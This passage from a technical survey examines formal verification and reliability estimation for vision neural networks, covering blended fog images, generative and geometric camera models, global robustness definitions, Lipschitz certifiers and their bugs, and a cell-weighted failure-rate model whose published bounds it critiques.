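Ghalan and colleagues point out that ten strengths at each of 133 poses give 10¹³³ combinations, too many to drive. Checking their criterion at these strengths takes only 1,330 evaluations of the network. Each strength affects only its own term in the sum, so the largest average is the average of the largest terms. Unlike these evaluations, the proof also covers the strengths between those ten.

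### Whether a blend is fog

Physicists often describe fog with Koschmieder's law. An object of colour J at distance d appears as

$$I(d)=J\,e^{-\beta d}+A\,\big(1-e^{-\beta d}\big)$$

where A is the colour of the fog and β its density. The factor e^(−βd) is the share of the object's own light that gets through. If we blend such an image with the clear one at strength s, the share becomes 1 − s(1 − e^(−βd)), which never drops below 1 − s however far away the object is.

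Suppose a fog lets 10% of light through at 50 metres, and an image of a road in that fog is blended half and half with a clear image of the same road. The blend lets 55% through at 50 metres, as would some real, thinner fog. At 200 metres, that thinner fog lets 9% through, but the blend still lets 50% through. Distant objects that should have vanished stay visible in the blend, which could matter to a network that looks far down the road to steer.

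Light from different sources adds up, so a blend of day and night images shows a possible scene, if we ignore how the camera converts light into pixel values. That scene has a dimmed daytime sun and dimmed headlights, whereas real dusk has a low sun, long shadows and headlights at full power.

Ghalan and colleagues had first tried Koschmieder's law itself as the disturbance model. It matched CARLA's fog images fairly well (R² = 0.848 on the road area), but they abandoned it because the network reacted far more strongly to the formula's fog than to the rendered fog. Formulas for night failed in the same way. The researchers left out rain because CARLA renders it with a random element that changes over time, which a line between two images cannot represent.

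Their reason for rejecting the formula also applies to the blends. The images at s = 0 and s = 1 are renders, but the paper reports no comparison between the network's response to a half-strength blend and its response to thinner fog rendered by CARLA. Until someone makes that comparison, the worst case at s = 0.41 is established only for blended images. Rendering several fog densities and joining neighbouring ones with short blends would keep the verified images closer to the simulator's fog.

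### Formulas, learned cameras and geometry

Blends suit this kind of verifier because if one pass of linear bounds certifies a set of images, it also certifies every weighted average of them, as Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues (2019) proved in *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations*. The same theorem can limit the verifier on rotations, since a weighted average of two rotated images may look like something else, and then one pass cannot certify a wide range of rotations.

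Their own method places a layer in front of the network that computes the changed image from a formula. For brightness b and contrast c, each pixel x between 0 and 1 becomes

$$g(x)=\min\{\max\{(1+c)\,x+b,\,0\},\,1\}$$

and two ReLU units per pixel compute this exactly. On a small traffic-sign network, Mohapatra and colleagues proved that the label survives rotations of up to 31.5 degrees on average, and a grid search found failures at 33.4 degrees. For a network on small photographs, the corresponding figures were 10.7 and 30.8 degrees.

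The premise is that the formula, applied to a stored photograph, gives the image the camera would have taken. This is a plausible assumption for a small roll of the camera but a poor one for nightfall. In the CARLA night images, the car's headlights brighten about a quarter of the pixels and the rest get darker, which no uniform change of brightness can reproduce. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (2024) combines a brightness change with a small independent error in every pixel. Adding such errors to the CARLA blends would cover images close to the blends as well as the blends themselves.

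A learned model can replace the formula. Katz, Corso and colleagues (2021), in *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, studied a network that steers a taxiing aircraft from images of 8 by 16 pixels. They trained a generative adversarial network, in which one network learns to produce images that another cannot distinguish from real ones. The image generator takes the aircraft's distance from the centreline, its heading and two numbers that capture other variation, such as where the dashes of the centreline fall. They verified the generator and controller as one network with four inputs, dividing the range of positions and headings into 16,384 cells. From a large set of starting states, the aircraft provably stays on the runway. If it starts on the runway at a heading within 10 degrees of the centreline, it also provably reaches a region near the centre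 within 16 seconds and remains there.

The proof covers only images that the generator can produce. Katz and colleagues computed how far each of 10,000 training images lies from the closest image in the generator's range. The distances were mostly small but not zero, so the proof does not strictly cover even the training images. Those images come from 200 metres of a single runway in a flight simulator. They left other weather and times of day to future work. The generator also produced flawed images near the limits of its two extra inputs, so they cut the ranges of these inputs from ±1 to ±0.8. This made the proof more meaningful for the remaining images but excluded the others.

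Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, dropped the extra inputs because they have no physical meaning and make the bounds very loose. Their model produces exactly one image for each physical state, so it covers only one kind of weather. In one of their tests, a car in CARLA has to brake behind a stopped vehicle without hitting it or stopping more than 3.5 metres short. The bounds were about four times tighter than with a generative adversarial network. But over 20 starting states, simulated drives with the model's images deviated from drives with CARLA's images by an average of 4.45% of the range of each state variable. A proof for the model therefore needs a margin before it applies even to CARLA, and an average over 20 starts is not enough to determine its size.

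Camera geometry allows stronger proofs when the scene is simple. In *NNLander-VeriF*, Santa Cruz and Shoukry (2022) wrote the equations of a pinhole camera as a ReLU network with hand-set weights and joined it to a network that lands an aircraft. The camera network draws the two edge lines of a runway on a black-and-white image of 16 by 16 pixels. Unlike the steering proofs, these proofs cover every aircraft position and angle within a region. Each region took 76 seconds on average, so the full grid of 4,096 would need about 86 hours. The proofs assume that the camera sees only two perfect lines. Santa Cruz and Shoukry acknowledge that the method cannot handle image noise and scales poorly with the number of pixels.

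*Correct-by-Construction Vision-based Pose Estimation using Geometric Generative Models* (Santa Cruz, Elfar and Shoukry, 2026) relaxes that premise. It describes how to train networks that estimate the camera's position and angle, with a guaranteed maximum error, from images of flat objects of known shape, such as stop signs and runway markings. The guarantee requires that the object is fully visible, that clearly different camera poses produce different images, and that the real black-and-white image differs from the computed one by no more than a set amount of pixel noise. Engineers can test the last condition on recordings with known camera positions. In a test on images of a traffic sign from an event camera, a sensor that registers changes in brightness, the errors stayed within the bound.

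More varied scenes need more complex geometry. *Verification of Visual Controllers via Compositional Geometric Transformations* (Estornell, Jung and Everett, 2025) splits the image into objects that move separately and computes guaranteed bounds for every pixel, so far for simple control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. The method requires knowing how each object's image shifts and rotates with the state of the system. *Abstract Rendering* (2025) deals with scenes made of Gaussian splats, clouds of soft-edged blobs that developers usually fit to photographs of a real place. Such scenes could extend the steering proofs to camera poses between the 133 they cover, provided that the fitted scene matches the road in each kind of weather.

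## Robustness properties stated over all inputs

The steering proofs depend on a model of the scene. A more ambitious approach is to drop the model and prove a property of the network over every possible input. For a camera with pixel values from 0 to 1, the possible inputs are all arrays of such values, including noise that no camera will ever record. These arrays form a box that contains the set X of real images, so a property that holds on the whole box also holds on X, in fog and at night, without a separate proof for each condition.

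### Pairs of inputs

A local certificate fixes one image and lets the other vary, whereas global robustness lets both vary. Fukuda, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Branch and Bound for Relational Verification of Neural Networks*, define it for one output f_ℓ over an input box Ω:

$$\forall x,x'\in\Omega:\ \max_i|x_i-x'_i|\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ |f_\ell(x)-f_\ell(x')|\le\delta$$

A network with this property is (ε, δ)-globally robust in that output. The definition suits controllers such as adaptive cruise control, where similar readings should lead to similar commands. The guarantee weakens with distance, because the outputs for two inputs that are k steps of length ε apart may differ by as much as kδ.

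For a classifier, the obvious counterpart is that any two inputs within ε of each other get the same label:

$$\forall x,x'\in\Omega:\ \|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(f(x))=\mathrm{class}(f(x'))$$

No classifier that uses at least two labels can give the same label to every pair of inputs within ε of each other. Along a straight line from an image labelled "stop" to one labelled "yield", divided into steps no longer than ε, the label must change at some step. The images before and after that step are within ε of each other but have different labels. This holds for any ε > 0, because a smaller ε only adds steps.

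Restricting the property to real images would not help much, because they form such chains too. Snow can cover a stop sign a few flakes at a time until nobody can read it, and a classifier that is correct at both ends has to change its answer somewhere in between. Any workable definition must therefore exempt a zone around the decision boundary.

### Three ways to exempt the boundary

Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, give the network an extra output ⊥, meaning "abstain". The property becomes

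$$\|x-x'\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \Rightarrow\ F(x)=F(x')\ \text{ or }\ F(x)=\bot\ \text{ or }\ F(x')=\bot$$

Here distance is Euclidean, the square root of the summed squared pixel changes. The network needs a rule for when to abstain, and the rule comes from a Lipschitz bound, a limit on how much the output can change per unit of change in the input. Let L_ij be such a limit for the difference between the scores of classes i and j. If j has the highest score at x, the network answers j only if

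$$f(x)_j-f(x)_i>\varepsilon L_{ij}\quad\text{for every } i\ne j$$

and otherwise abstains. Suppose that "stop" scores 5.0, its closest rival 3.2, and that L_ij is 4.5 for this pair. At ε = 0.3 the difference can shrink by at most 1.35, which is less than the lead of 1.8, so "stop" stands as far as this rival is concerned.

Athavale, Bartocci and colleagues proposed in 2024 to require robustness only where the network is confident. The usual measure of confidence, conf, turns the scores into positive numbers that add up to 1 and takes the largest. With a threshold τ, the property is

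$$\|x-x'\|\le\varepsilon\ \text{ and }\ \mathrm{conf}(f(x))>\tau\ \Rightarrow\ \mathrm{class}(f(x))=\mathrm{class}(f(x'))$$

Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, consider the 2024 version too strict. If a network labels a photograph "dog" with 95% confidence, and changing a few pixels makes the label "cat" with 60% confidence, the network violates that version at any τ below 0.95. Their symmetric version also requires conf(f(x′)) > τ, so only two confident and conflicting answers count as a violation. The 2024 version gives every confident input a local certificate of radius ε without further computation. The symmetric version does not, because a neighbour may have a different label with low confidence. It therefore protects a system only if the system discards answers below τ.

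Kabaha and Drachsler-Cohen (2024), in *Verification of Neural Networks' Global Robustness*, do not fix the threshold in advance but look for the lowest one that works. Their property concerns one class c and a disturbance function g, whose parameters θ could describe a change of brightness, for example. If κ_c(x) is the network's confidence in class c, the aim is to find

$$\delta_c^*=\min\{\delta:\ \kappa_c(x)>\delta\Rightarrow \mathrm{class}(f(g(x,\theta)))=c\ \text{ for all } x,\theta\}$$

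This amounts to finding the most confident input whose label the disturbance can change, a search that they hand to a mixed-integer solver.

A confidence threshold can also make the property vacuous. Dividing all of a network's scores by 100 changes none of its labels but moves every confidence value towards 1 divided by the number of classes. If no input then exceeds τ, the property is true but guarantees nothing. (The Lipschitz rule does not have this problem, because L_ij shrinks along with the scores.) Athavale and colleagues acknowledge the risk and look for at least one input above the threshold. Finding one shows only that the property is not completely vacuous, and a vehicle maker would want to know what share of real images exceeds τ.

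### Verifying two copies at once

To prove a property of pairs of inputs, a verifier runs two copies of the network, one on x and one on x′. Computing limits for each copy separately is sound but far too loose. For example, if the input to a ReLU unit ranges from −1 to 1 in both copies, each output ranges from 0 to 1, and subtracting these ranges allows a difference of up to 1. But if the two inputs are at most 0.1 apart, the outputs are too, because a ReLU never increases the distance between two numbers. Newer tools track limits on the difference through the layers, along with the limits on each copy.

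Athavale and colleagues do this with zonotopes, sets that result from applying linear maps to a box. For an input with centre c and half-width r, they write the pair as

$$x=c+\big(r-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\big)u+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}v,\qquad x'=c+\big(r-\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\big)u+\tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}v'$$

where u, v and v′ each range from −1 to 1. The shared number u chooses a place in the domain, and v and v′ move the two inputs independently within a small halo around it. This describes exactly the pairs that lie in the domain and are at most ε apart.

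At the output, the tool, TwoSafe, checks for each pair of different classes j and k whether the first copy could output j and the second k with the required confidence. Confidence above τ requires a lead of more than ln(τ/(1−τ)), about 2.2 for τ = 0.9, over every other score, so a linear program can check each pair. If every program is infeasible, the property holds. Otherwise, TwoSafe splits the problem by halving the range of u, v or v′. The resulting pieces overlap slightly, so no pair of inputs is lost. Cutting the domain in two, as in the proofs for aircraft systems, would lose every pair with one input on each side of the cut.

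The earlier tool for this property had verified networks of up to 15 ReLU units. The table gives the lowest threshold for which TwoSafe found a proof within two hours, and how long the proof took.

| Network | Inputs | ReLU units | ε | One input confident | Both inputs confident |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bar-exam prediction | 4 | 7 | 0.1 | τ = 0.6, 1.5 s | τ = 0.6, 2 s |
| Particle detection at CERN | 16 | 80 | 0.001 | τ = 0.9, 0.7 s | τ = 0.8, 58 s |
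| ACAS Xu | 5 | 300 | 0.001 | τ = 0.7, 6,742 s | τ = 0.6, 6,914 s |
| Activity from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.001 | τ = 0.6, 1.4 s | τ = 0.6, 11 s |
| Activity from wearable sensors | 561 | 500 | 0.01 | τ = 0.99, 2.5 s | τ = 0.9, 11 s |

On the networks other than the bar-exam one, the earlier tool ran out of time or memory or reported false counterexamples. The activity result is the most impressive, since it covers the full range of all 561 inputs and needed no splitting, though training had pushed many of that network's weights towards zero, which makes verification easier. The disturbances are also small. An ε of 0.001 is one two-thousandth of each input's range, and at ε = 0.01 and τ = 0.6 TwoSafe found a counterexample even to the weaker symmetric property.

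The ACAS Xu result is the weakest of the five. It covers only narrow bands of distance and speed. It may also be vacuous, because it is the only case in which Athavale and colleagues found no input above the threshold.

Fukuda and colleagues apply branch and bound to the (ε, δ) property. If Δ is the difference between the two copies' inputs to a ReLU unit, the difference between the unit's outputs lies between 0 and Δ. Plotted against Δ, the possible output differences form two triangles that meet at zero, and linear bounds that enclose both include many impossible values. Their method, SABRE, treats Δ ≥ 0 and Δ ≤ 0 as separate cases, each with a single triangle that linear bounds describe exactly. On a tiny example network, this bounded the output difference between −0.067 and 0.15. The conventional method, which splits on the sign of one copy's input, gave bounds of −0.15 and 0.15.

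The evaluation covered 817 queries on networks with 305 to 9,518 neurons, with time limits between 7 minutes and 2 hours. An existing method without splitting solved 115 queries, and SABRE solved another 204, for a total of 319, or 39%. The share solved was 47% for ACAS Xu, 36% for a traffic-sign network with 6,287 neurons and 21% for a network on small photographs. On the photographs at the smallest ε, conventional splitting solved 16 queries and SABRE solved 5.

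These networks are far larger than TwoSafe's, but the claims about the image networks are global only in name, because their domain Ω is a small box around one test image. For the digits and photographs, the box extends at most 12/256, or 0.047, to each side, which is too small to include a second digit from the test set. For images, SABRE therefore proves a local statement about pairs of inputs. Among the results here, the largest input for which a verifier has covered the whole domain is the activity network's, with 561 numbers, about a fifth as many as in the smallest traffic-sign image.

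### Checking each image on the road

A Lipschitz bound avoids the search over pairs. *Lipschitz Thinking*, a tutorial by Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026), describes networks designed to have a small known constant. Each layer multiplies its input by a matrix, which stretches distances by at most a certain factor, and a ReLU does not stretch them at all. Multiplying the factors of all the layers gives a constant L for the whole network, valid for every input. If the highest score at x is f(x)_y, the answer cannot change within the Euclidean radius

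$$r(x)=\frac{f(x)_y-\max_{j\ne y}f(x)_j}{\sqrt2\,L}$$

The factor √2 accounts for the top score falling while a competing score rises. The formula uses only scores the network already computes, so certifying an input takes a single run of the network.

For an ordinary network, the product of the factors is usually so large that r(x) is useless, because multiplying them treats every layer as stretching the same disturbance as much as it can. The constraint therefore has to be part of the network's design and training. Leino and colleagues include the abstain output in training, so the network learns to keep its scores far enough apart.

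The system can then check every live image and reject those without a certificate at radius ε. Nobody has to divide the domain into boxes or choose test images in advance. For any input, the system either rejects it or gives an answer that no change smaller than ε could alter. How often it rejects inputs remains an open question.

Tobler, Syeda and Murray (2025), in *A Formally Verified Robustness Certifier for Neural Networks (Extended Version)*, measured this for three networks trained with the method of Leino and colleagues. Their certifier takes about 8 milliseconds per answer, regardless of network size.

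| | Handwritten digits | Clothing (Fashion MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius ε | 0.3 | 0.25 | 0.141 |
| Accuracy without rejection | 98.4% | 89.1% | 57.7% |
| Rejected | 4.26% | 16.35% | 53.88% |
| Accepted and right | 95.40% | 79.54% | 35.95% |
| Accepted and wrong | 0.34% | 4.11% | 10.17% |
| Time to compute the bounds, once | 17 min | 20 min | 19 h |

Attacks changed the label of 2.54% of the digits, so more than half of the rejections there were justified. Rejection also removes many errors, since wrong answers tend to have narrow leads. On the photographs, however, 22% of the accepted answers are still wrong. The type of network partly explains these results. Tobler and colleagues report that the best Lipschitz-bounded networks accept and correctly classify 78.1% of the same photographs at the same radius, so those networks reject at most 21.9%. The 78.1%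 figure comes from certification code that has no formal proof.

The radius of 0.141 is small. A Euclidean change of that size, spread evenly over the 3,072 values of a photograph, shifts each value by about 0.0025, less than one step on the scale from 0 to 255. Fog changes an image far more, but that change does not have to fit inside the radius, because the system checks each foggy image separately.

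Every rejection needs a fallback. ACAS Xu could consult its lookup table, whereas a car might rely on another sensor, use the previous image or slow down. At 30 images per second, a rejection rate of 4% means more than one rejected image every second on average. Isolated rejections would do little harm if the car can use the previous image, but a long run of them would be harmful. The top score's lead over the others probably narrows when an image is dim or blurred, so rejections may cluster at dusk and in fog, and a rejection rate measured on a clean test set would not show this clustering. The stability guarantee holds for any mix of images, but the rejection rate depends on the operational profile.

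### When the certification code is wrong

Tobler and colleagues showed with counterexamples that the original software of Leino and colleagues could certify answers that were not robust. One fault was in the routine that estimates how much each layer stretches distances. To avoid dividing by zero, the routine added a tiny constant, which made the estimates far too small when a layer had very small weights. Tobler and colleagues took an ordinary digit classifier and repeatedly halved the weights of one layer while doubling those of the next, which hardly affects the true Lipschitz constants. By the software's measure, 98.42% of test images were then both correctly classified and robust at radius 1.58. Tobler and colleagues found disturbances that changed the labels of 8,682 certified images out of the 10,000 in the test set.

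The software also certified the answer at any radius when all classes had exactly the same score, although such an input lies on the decision boundary. An attacker who knows the weights can search for inputs of this kind, and Tobler and colleagues found some for all three image sets. A third fault came from rounding, which made the software compute a Lipschitz constant of zero for extremely small weights and certify everything.

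Even without bugs, the estimation method, power iteration, is unsuitable for a proof because it approaches the true stretching factor from below, so stopping early can give a constant that is too small. Tobler and colleagues replaced it with a method that approaches from above, and wrote their certifier in Dafny, a language whose verifier checks code against a written specification. On the three networks in the table, the new certifier accepts between 0.02 and 0.30 percentage points fewer images than the old one. The faults therefore made little difference for networks trained in good faith, and they matter mainly when someone else supplies the weights or chooses the inputs. The new certifier so far handles only simple fully connected networks, and its proof, like those of other verifiers, does not account for rounding in the deployed network.

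### Stability without correctness

With a correct certifier, a Lipschitz-bounded network guarantees that, for every image in the domain X, the system either rejects the image or gives an answer that is stable within ε. Unlike any collection of local certificates, this guarantee requires no description of X and no choice of test images.

However, the statement does not limit the failure probability λ. If we permute the class names of any network with this property so that each class gets a different name, with "stop" becoming "yield", "yield" becoming "no entry" and so on, the new network is wrong wherever the old one was right. Its confidence values, Lipschitz constants, rejections and leads between scores are unchanged, so every form of global robustness above still holds after the permutation.

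Brau and colleagues make the same point about individual certificates, that a network that is confidently wrong at an input stays wrong throughout the certified radius. They add that certifying correctness would require the true answer at run time, which no current method can supply. A global robustness proof therefore does not change the upper limit on λ from the opening argument. Only regions where someone has established the right answer count towards U, even if the network is stable over a much larger part of the domain.

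## Failure rates from cells weighted by how often they occur

Global robustness does not specify the right answer in each region or the probability that an input from the road lands there. A group at the University of Liverpool and its partners built a reliability model that includes both. They presented it in a 2021 workshop paper and then in a longer article by Dong and colleagues. The article's stated aim is to connect evidence of local robustness to safety claims about a whole system.

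The argument for weighting cells by how often they occur starts from the limits of worst-case proofs. Hardly any network withstands every disturbance of every input, and every practical application tolerates some risk above zero. One counterexample shows that the network can fail in a region, but a safety engineer also wants to know how much of the region fails and how often the vehicle meets it. Ordinary test accuracy leaves out how the network behaves close to each test image. The model is meant to combine evidence about this local behavior with evidence about how often the vehicle meets each region, and it states its assumptions explicitly enough for an assessor to challenge each one.

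### Splitting the failure rate

Divide the input space X into m cells c₁ to c_m that do not overlap and together fill it. The integral that defines λ then splits into one integral per cell:

$$\lambda=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\int_{c_i}I(x)\,\mathrm{Op}(x)\,dx=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i$$

Opᵢ is the probability that the next input falls in cell i, and λᵢ is the probability that the network errs, given that the input is from cell i. The second equality only multiplies and divides each term by Opᵢ, so the formula is exact and needs no assumptions.

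Suppose a sign classifier fails on 0.1% of images by day, 1% at night and 10% in snow, and that these conditions make up 90%, 9% and 1% of its images. Then the overall failure rate λ is 0.0009 + 0.0009 + 0.001, or 0.28%. In a region where the shares are 81% day, 9% night and 10% snow, the same failure rates give 1.17%. The formula's main practical advantage is that we can calculate the new figure without running the network again. The difficulty is in finding the failure rate for each condition and how often each condition occurs.

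### Four steps on a unit square

Dong and colleagues demonstrate the method on a student challenge that Siemens set in 2021. An assessor secretly chooses a region of the unit square and a probability distribution, draws points from the distribution, and labels them red inside the region and green outside. Contestants train a classifier on the labelled points and must give a trustworthy upper limit on the probability that it mislabels the next point. Siemens suggested that a limit of 10⁻³ or lower could be enough for safety-related uses, and that safety-critical uses need a far lower one. The classifier in the worked example is apparently not a neural network, since the project's code page, *The Reliability Assessment Model (RAM) for Deep Learning Classifiers*, describes random forests (collections of decision trees) for the two-dimensional data. The steps are the same either way, because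 the method treats the classifier as a black box.

1. **Partition.** The smallest distance between a red and a green point in the data was 0.004013, which serves as the estimate of r, the distance within which the true label should not change. Cells 0.004 wide give 250 × 250 = 62,500 cells.
2. **Cell probabilities.** Kernel density estimation places a smooth bump on every data point and averages the bumps. The density at a cell's centre, multiplied by the cell's area of 0.000016, is the estimate of Opᵢ. Refitting the density to resampled data gives its variance.
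3. **Failure rate per cell.** A cell that contains data points takes their label as the truth. For an empty cell, the classifier labels random points from the cell and the majority answer counts as the truth. A cell containing points with different labels gets the worst value, λᵢ = 1. In all other cells, λᵢ is the share of random points whose predicted label differs from the assumed truth.
4. **Assembly.** The estimate of λ is the sum of the products of the two estimates. Its variance and the upper bound are

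$$V[\lambda]=\sum_i\Big(E[\lambda_i]^2V[\mathrm{Op}_i]+E[\mathrm{Op}_i]^2V[\lambda_i]+V[\lambda_i]V[\mathrm{Op}_i]\Big)$$

$$U=E[\lambda]+z\sqrt{V[\lambda]}$$

with z = 1.96 for 97.5% confidence.

The method rests on seven assumptions. Dong and colleagues discuss them frankly.

| | Assumption | Their reservation or remedy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | True labels are constant within some distance r, and the data suffice to estimate r | r is hard to estimate; update it as labelled data come in |
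| 2 | The data are a sample from the operational profile | May not hold, since developers usually collect balanced training data |
| 3 | All points in a cell smaller than r share one true label | Cells with conflicting labels count as failing everywhere |
| 4 | In every cell, the classifier does better than random guessing | A strong assumption if there are regions where it fails badly |
| 5 | Inputs are spread evenly within a cell | Real variation, such as lighting, may follow another distribution |
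| 6 | The estimates of all λᵢ and Opᵢ are independent | Hard to justify in practice |
| 7 | For images, sampling the regions is the main source of uncertainty | Arguable if the sample is much smaller than the set it comes from |

### A bound below the observed error

The table gives the results for the Siemens data and two further synthetic datasets, one sparse and one dense. The last row gives U, calculated from the printed variances.

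| | Siemens data | Sparse data | Dense data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cells | 62,500 | 62,500 | 250,000 |
| Test error | 0.0180 | 0.0800 | 0.0079 |
| Average failure rate, all cells equal | 0.002982 | 0.008025 | 0.004739 |
| Weighted estimate of λ | 0.004891 | 0.008290 | 0.005249 |
| Printed variance | 0.000004 | 0.000014 | 0.000002 |
| Printed upper bound (97.5%) | 0.004899 | 0.008319 | 0.005252 |
| Upper bound with the square root | 0.0088 | 0.0156 | 0.0080 |

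All three printed upper bounds lie below the test error. This casts doubt on them, because the test error on points drawn from the profile is an unbiased estimate of λ. Siemens Mobility, describing what appears to be the same exercise, lists independent and representative data among its simplifications, so the profile is unlikely to have changed between training and testing. On 1,000 test points, an error of 0.0180 would mean 18 mistakes, whereas a failure rate of 0.0049 would produce about five. Dong and colleagues read the low average over the cells as a sign that the classifier is robust, but robustness cannot lower the rate at which a classifier errs on ordinary inputs.

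The most likely cause is the vote in the empty cells. If the classifier is wrong on 10% of a cell, the vote gives the right label and the estimate is 10%. If it is wrong on 90%, the vote gives the wrong label and the estimate is again 10%. If it is wrong everywhere, the vote is unanimous and the estimate is zero.

Such cells are probably common near the border between the classes. Suppose the true border is a nearly vertical line across the square, the classifier's line is 0.018 to one side, and inputs are spread evenly. The classifier then errs on 1.8% of inputs, all in the strip between the lines. The strip is four to five cells wide, and in most of its cells the classifier gives the same wrong answer throughout. Those that are empty count as having no errors. Votes are mixed only in the 250 or so cells that the classifier's line crosses, where on average about a quarter of each cell is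 outvoted. The estimated failure rate is therefore 250 × 0.25 / 62,500 = 0.001, and it would be the same if the classifier's line were ten times further from the true border.

The data points correct this only in the cells that contain them. With 1,000 points, at least 61,500 of the 62,500 cells are empty. The points in the Siemens example also appear to be the training set, of which the classifier misclassifies only 0.05%. The results on the three datasets are consistent with this explanation. The estimate is about a tenth of the test error for the sparse data, about a quarter for the Siemens data and two thirds for the dense data.

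Assumption 4, that the classifier does better than guessing in each cell, is meant to rule out cells where it is mostly wrong. This works with two classes, because doing better than guessing then means being right more than half the time. But with the 43 classes of the traffic-sign benchmark, guessing is right 2.3% of the time. A network that is right on 30% of a cell and gives the same wrong answer on the other 70% satisfies the assumption, yet the majority vote in that cell picks the wrong class.

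The safeguard also doesn't cover cells that straddle the border. The cell width is just below the smallest distance between a red and a green point, so no cell can contain both colours, and the rule that sets λᵢ to 1 never applies to the data that determined the width. More points would bring the closest red and green ones closer together, because the assessor's region has a sharp edge.

The printed bound also doesn't follow from the printed variance. For the Siemens data, the bound is given as 0.004899, which is 0.004891 + 1.96 × 0.000004. The formula requires the square root of the variance, 0.002, which gives about 0.0088. The other two columns show the same pattern, and the journal article repeats the workshop paper's figures. Either the calculation left out the square root or the values labelled as variances are standard deviations.

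The mislabelled column is the more likely explanation. With 62,500 cells of similar weight, errors in single cells largely cancel. The variance formula could produce 0.000004 only if the estimated cell probabilities were typically off by several times their own size. If the column is mislabelled, the printed bounds follow the formula. On the other reading, the bounds still lie below the test error for the Siemens and the sparse data, and just above it for the dense data.

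If the column does contain standard deviations, the method's stated uncertainty in λ is about 0.2%, which is far too small. This small figure comes from assumption 6. But the bumps in the density estimate have a width parameter of 0.2, or 50 cells, so neighbouring cells take their probabilities from the same data points and their errors go in the same direction. If the density around the class border were 10% too low everywhere, λ would be off by about 0.0005, roughly sixty times the margin that the bound adds. The variance formula also leaves out wrong labels.

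### Proofs in place of samples

A formal verifier can replace the random points in step 3. If it proves that the network gives the right answer throughout cell i, then λᵢ = 0 with no sampling error, and assumption 5 is unnecessary for that cell. A counterexample shows only that λᵢ is above zero, and an undecided query leaves it anywhere between 0 and 1. Setting λᵢ to 1 for every cell without a proof gives a worst-case bound:

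$$\lambda=\sum_{i\ \text{proved}}\mathrm{Op}_i\cdot 0+\sum_{i\ \text{not proved}}\mathrm{Op}_i\,\lambda_i\ \le\ 1-\sum_{i\ \text{proved}}\mathrm{Op}_i$$

This is the limit 1 − Op(U) from the opening argument, with the proved cells as U. The bound holds however errors in different cells depend on each other. It requires only the probability of the proved cells taken together and the correct label in each of them.

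The total probability of the proved cells is easier to obtain than a density for every cell. A developer could record images from the road and count how many land in proved cells. These images do not need labels, because the proof establishes that the network's answer is right. With labels, the developer could count the errors directly, and the bound would be at least as tight. If the profile changes, the proofs remain valid and the developer only has to repeat the count.

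Even with perfect proofs, the bound depends on how finely the cells divide the border between classes, because a cell that the true border crosses contains points from both classes. A straight border that runs through a row of cells across the unit square crosses N of the N² cells. With an evenly spread profile, the bound is then at best 1/N, or 0.004 for the grid in the example. Reaching the 10⁻³ that Siemens suggested requires a million cells.

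Labelling takes far more work, since someone has to establish the right answer for every empty cell. If we count only cells that contain a labelled point, 1,000 points cover at most 1.6% of the square. With an evenly spread profile, the upper bound on the failure rate is then 0.984. The method with voting gives 0.0049 for the Siemens data, so nearly all of its apparent precision comes from labels the classifier supplied itself.

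When a verifier can prove only part of a cell, Dong and colleagues count the rest as failing, so the cell's failure rate is the unproved share of its volume. (The article sets the rate to the proved share, presumably by mistake.) This method is reasonable for two inputs but not for images. A proved box 99% as wide as the cell in every direction covers 98% of a two-dimensional cell. For a digit image with 784 pixels, it covers 0.99⁷⁸⁴, or 0.04%, of the cell's volume.

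In their comparison on single images, the verifier AI2 was tried on four balls, one for each of four image networks, and verified none of them, although sampling put the failure rate at 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ or less for three. The balls have a radius of 0.3 for digits and 0.1 for photographs, chosen from the distance between images with different labels. These radii may be much larger than those at which a verifier succeeds, and smaller cells would each have lower probability.

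A verifier can also do the weighting itself. In *Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2024) compute lower and upper limits on the probability of an output, given a distribution of the inputs. For an unsafe output, the lower limit is the total probability of the boxes proved unsafe, and adding the probability of the undecided boxes gives the upper limit. Splitting the undecided boxes narrows the gap. Boetius and colleagues prove that their algorithm is sound, and report that it cut solving times on existing benchmarks from tens of minutes to tens of seconds. The user has to supply the input distribution and a definition of "unsafe" that a program can evaluate. For a controller with a few bounded inputs, a user could conceivably supply both, and the upper limit could then be quite tight.

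### From a square to photographs

Images have too many pixels for a division into cells, so Dong and colleagues train a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a few numbers and the other reconstructs it. They use 8 numbers for handwritten digits and 16 for photographs, and estimate the density of the data in this compressed space, known as the latent space. A ball of pixel values around each reconstructed image takes the place of a cell, and the density at its data point becomes its weight wᵢ. They then draw k of these balls at random and estimate the failure rate in each by multilevel splitting, a sampling method for rare events. The overall estimate is a weighted average:

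$$\hat\lambda=\frac{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i\,\hat\lambda_i}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}w_i}$$

They tested two networks per dataset. One had normal training and the other adversarial training, which uses images altered to mislead the network.

| | Digits, normal | Digits, adversarial | Photographs, normal | Photographs, adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test error | 2.35% | 2.12% | 8.54% | 16.28% |
| Radius of the balls | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
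| Balls examined | 70,000 | 70,000 | 25,000 | 25,000 |
| Estimate of λ | 0.047% | 0.018% | 31.5% | 9.7% |

For digits, the estimates of λ are about 50 and 120 times lower than the test error. For the normally trained photograph network, the estimate is almost four times higher than the test error. Adversarial training nearly doubled the photograph network's test error but cut its estimated λ by two thirds, so which photograph network is better depends on the measure used.

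Part of the difference comes from the images in the balls. Under assumption 5, a random point in a ball of radius 0.1 is an image with every colour value shifted independently by up to 25 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. Few cameras produce such images, so the 31.5% reflects the network's performance on blurred reconstructions with heavy pixel noise. If the test set represents the profile, 8.54% is the better estimate of λ as the model defines it.

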